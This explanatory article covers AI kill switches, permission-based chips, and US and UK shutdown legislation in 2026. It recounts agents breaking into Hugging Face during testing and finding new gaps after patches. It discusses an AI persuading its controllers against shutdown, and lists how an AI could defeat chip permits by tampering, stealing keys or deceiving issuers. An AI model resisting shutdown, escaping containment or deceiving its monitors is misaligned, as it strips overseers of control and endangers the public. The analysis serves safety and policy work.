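Vermeer says that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is easy. A company that earns $20 billion a year from a model loses about $55 million for every day it is off, and some customers may switch to a competitor permanently. But if the danger is real, much of the harm could fall on other people. The company therefore has a reason to wait for more evidence than the public would want.

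Switching off an AI system is a harder decision when other organisations depend on it. Papernot expects computing power to become harder to use as an off switch as institutions automate more of their work, because legitimate services would stop too. If people gradually let AI systems make more of their decisions, turning the systems off would also become more disruptive with each new task. A hospital can manage without its AI for a week if it still has enough staff to do the work, but it might not if it let those staff go five years ago.

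Somebody then has to decide whether to trigger an emergency response. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI should trigger one. OpenAI's on-call staff had to make that kind of judgement on 27 June, and they let the test continue. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers agree on procedures for escalating a warning and practise them regularly.

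People can also become attached to a system and resist its removal. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Some users thought of GPT-4o as a friend or relied on its style of writing, and after they complained, OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Users' attachment had delayed the change by about six months, without any planning by the model. OpenAI would presumably have been less accommodating in an emergency.

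Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, argues that a system much more intelligent than people could talk whoever controlled the switch out of using it. The persuasion experiments don't show that today's models could do this to a trained guard who expected them to try, but a future system might be much more persuasive.

An AI's chance of talking its way out of a shutdown would depend heavily on how the company divides the authority to order one. Suppose five people control the switch, and the AI has an independent 50% chance of persuading each of them to leave it on. If all five must agree to a shutdown, the AI needs to persuade only one of them, and its chance of success is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. If any one of them can order a shutdown, the AI must persuade all five, and its chance is 0.5^5, or about 3%. The second rule is safer but would lead to more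 unnecessary shutdowns, which companies would accept more easily if restarting were quick.

### Partial shutdowns and chips that need permission

A company is more likely to use a kill switch that can restrict an AI system in stages than one that can only turn it off. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, describes a kill switch as a set of actions that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" an AI system. If an agent behaves suspiciously, its operator might first slow it down, then take away its internet access, then suspend it and move its work to an older model. This way, a bank could keep processing payments while engineers investigated.

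These steps work only on systems that the operator controls, and only if the operator notices something is wrong. They also leave a dangerous system running while people decide whether to go further. Slowing an agent to a tenth of its speed helps against an attack that needs thousands of actions, but does little against one that needs a single well-chosen email. OpenAI's partial measures in early July closed some of the gaps its agents had used, but the agents had found others by 8 July.

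A switch built into the hardware could work outside the company that runs the model. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests building data-centre chips that stop working unless they receive a message from the authorities every minute.

The authorities could sign each permit with a secret key, and the chip could check the signature and date to prevent forged or reused permits. An AI could block a "stop" command by cutting the chip's connection to the outside world, but under this design, that would also cut off the permits and only make the chip stop sooner. To keep running, the AI would have to tamper with the chip, steal the key, or convince the people who issue permits that nothing was wrong.

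One-minute permits may be too short. Suppose each permit has a one-in-a-million chance of getting lost, and a company is training a model on 100,000 chips. On average, one of the chips would stop every ten minutes, and one stopped chip can hold up the whole job. Day-long permits would cause far fewer accidental stops, but a rogue AI could then keep running for up to a day after the authorities decided to stop it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed that AI chips should need licences that their owners renew periodically.

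The millions of AI chips already in data centres don't have such a switch, and replacing them all would take years. Countries that make their own chips could leave it out. The switch would also give enormous power to whoever controlled the permits. A hostile government or a thief with access to the system could shut down every data centre that relied on it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the break-in, Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to require off switches, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917. The draft Lieu published is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so that incident can't have shaped the text.

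The draft bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million to rent at market prices. A company would have duties under the bill if it operates such a system or a product that includes one, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions every year.

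Companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider whether to require gradual measures, such as slowing a system down or switching to an earlier version, and whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

Four kinds of incident would allow the department to step in, as long as they happened outside structured testing:

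- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by getting unauthorised access to its own weights or changing its safety restrictions.

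The last of these is very broad. A customer-service agent that gave out unauthorised refunds to get better reviews might qualify. The bill deals with this by requiring orders to be proportionate, which leaves much to the judgement of whoever runs the department.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to do anything from suspending one account to shutting the system down, after deciding that an incident has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to save the weights and activity records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed, which the department would then check. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals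 court within 60 days.

The department could fine a company up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. Even the larger fine may be too small, because if a system brings in more than $7.3 billion a year, or about $20 million a day, paying the fine could be cheaper than losing the revenue. The department would also have to hold a hearing before imposing the fine. The threat of a lawsuit might matter more, because the department could ask the Attorney General to take the company to court straight away.

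### How far would the Act reach?

The Act would work best for a model on its owner's servers. Big AI companies can presumably shut down their own public models already, but no American law guarantees it, as one of the bill's supporters pointed out in a statement quoted by Roll Call. The bill would also settle who in the government can order a shutdown. But the revenue condition leaves a gap, because a laboratory could spend billions on a powerful model, sell nothing, and have no duties under the bill.

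An order could stop the model that makes the agents' decisions, but the owners of the systems the agents had broken into would still have to clean them up. It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the July incident, which began during structured testing, because the bill exempts such testing. The department could argue that the exemption no longer applied once the agents were inside another company's computers, but OpenAI's lawyers might disagree. Clearer wording in the bill would avoid this dispute.

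The reporting deadline is also long compared with how fast agents can act. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If OpenAI's staff had recognised the activity on 27 June as a reportable incident, the deadline would have been 12 July, the day after the agents got into Hugging Face.

The Act would do little about open-weight models. A company that published a model and earned $500 million from hosting it would have to be able to shut down its own service, but that wouldn't affect anyone who had downloaded the files. The department would have to consider how developers release their weights when it updated the definitions. If it required developers to be able to shut down every copy, it would in effect ban them from publishing the weights, since nobody can meet that requirement once the weights are public. American regulators would also have little power over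 a Chinese developer with no business in the United States.

The Act would be nearly useless against a rogue AI that had already spread, because the department would have no company to give the order to. It could help earlier, because it would let the government order a shutdown once an AI had gained access to its own weights, even if the AI hadn't yet copied them anywhere.

### Washington and London in autumn 2026

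Support for off switches grew in September, when several AI leaders called for slower development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that kill switches might need to be mandatory. In 2023, the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had written more calmly that AI's risks were real but manageable. He compared AI to cars, which people didn't ban after the first crash but made safer with speed limits, licences and other rules. That is a good model for accidents that people can recover and learn from, but it would help less with a rogue AI that nobody could stop, because there might be no second chance.

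On 16 September the Republican senator John Kennedy tried to speed his AI Emergency Button Act through the Senate. The bill would require companies to build an off switch but let them decide whether to use it, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) explains. Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study superintelligence first. Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

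The thresholds in Lieu's bill partly address Paul's objection, because few medical programs cost $100 million in computing power or earn $500 million a year. A product built on someone else's large model could still fall under the bill if it earned enough. But the larger obstacle seems to be lack of interest. Kennedy saw "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for regulating AI, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

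Other proposals have fared no better. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three AI bills before Congress in mid-September, including one from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, and senators expected none of them to move. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before November's elections. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that a Republican objection blocked another AI safety bill, from the Democratic senator Mark Warner, around the start of October. Lieu's bill was still in committee in mid-September. Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and he will have to reintroduce it.

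In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel worked with the campaign group ControlAI on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it would let a minister order data centres in the country to shut down as a last resort during an AI emergency. Computer Weekly reports that data centres would have to install equipment to make this possible. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones also proposed an amendment, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

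On 11 September, the British government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch". Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off". A spokesperson argued that blocking models in Britain wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a comment by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who agreed that an emergency switch would do little to protect the British from superintelligences built in America.

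Sobel's amendment was about data centres on British soil. Britain can't turn off a model in Virginia, but a rogue AI could use British data centres too. If it had spread across twenty countries, each country would need the legal power and the equipment to clear it from its own data centres, and they would all have to act at about the same time. Vermeer recommends preparing that sort of coordinated response before a crisis. A country without the power to shut down its own data centres would have less to contribute.
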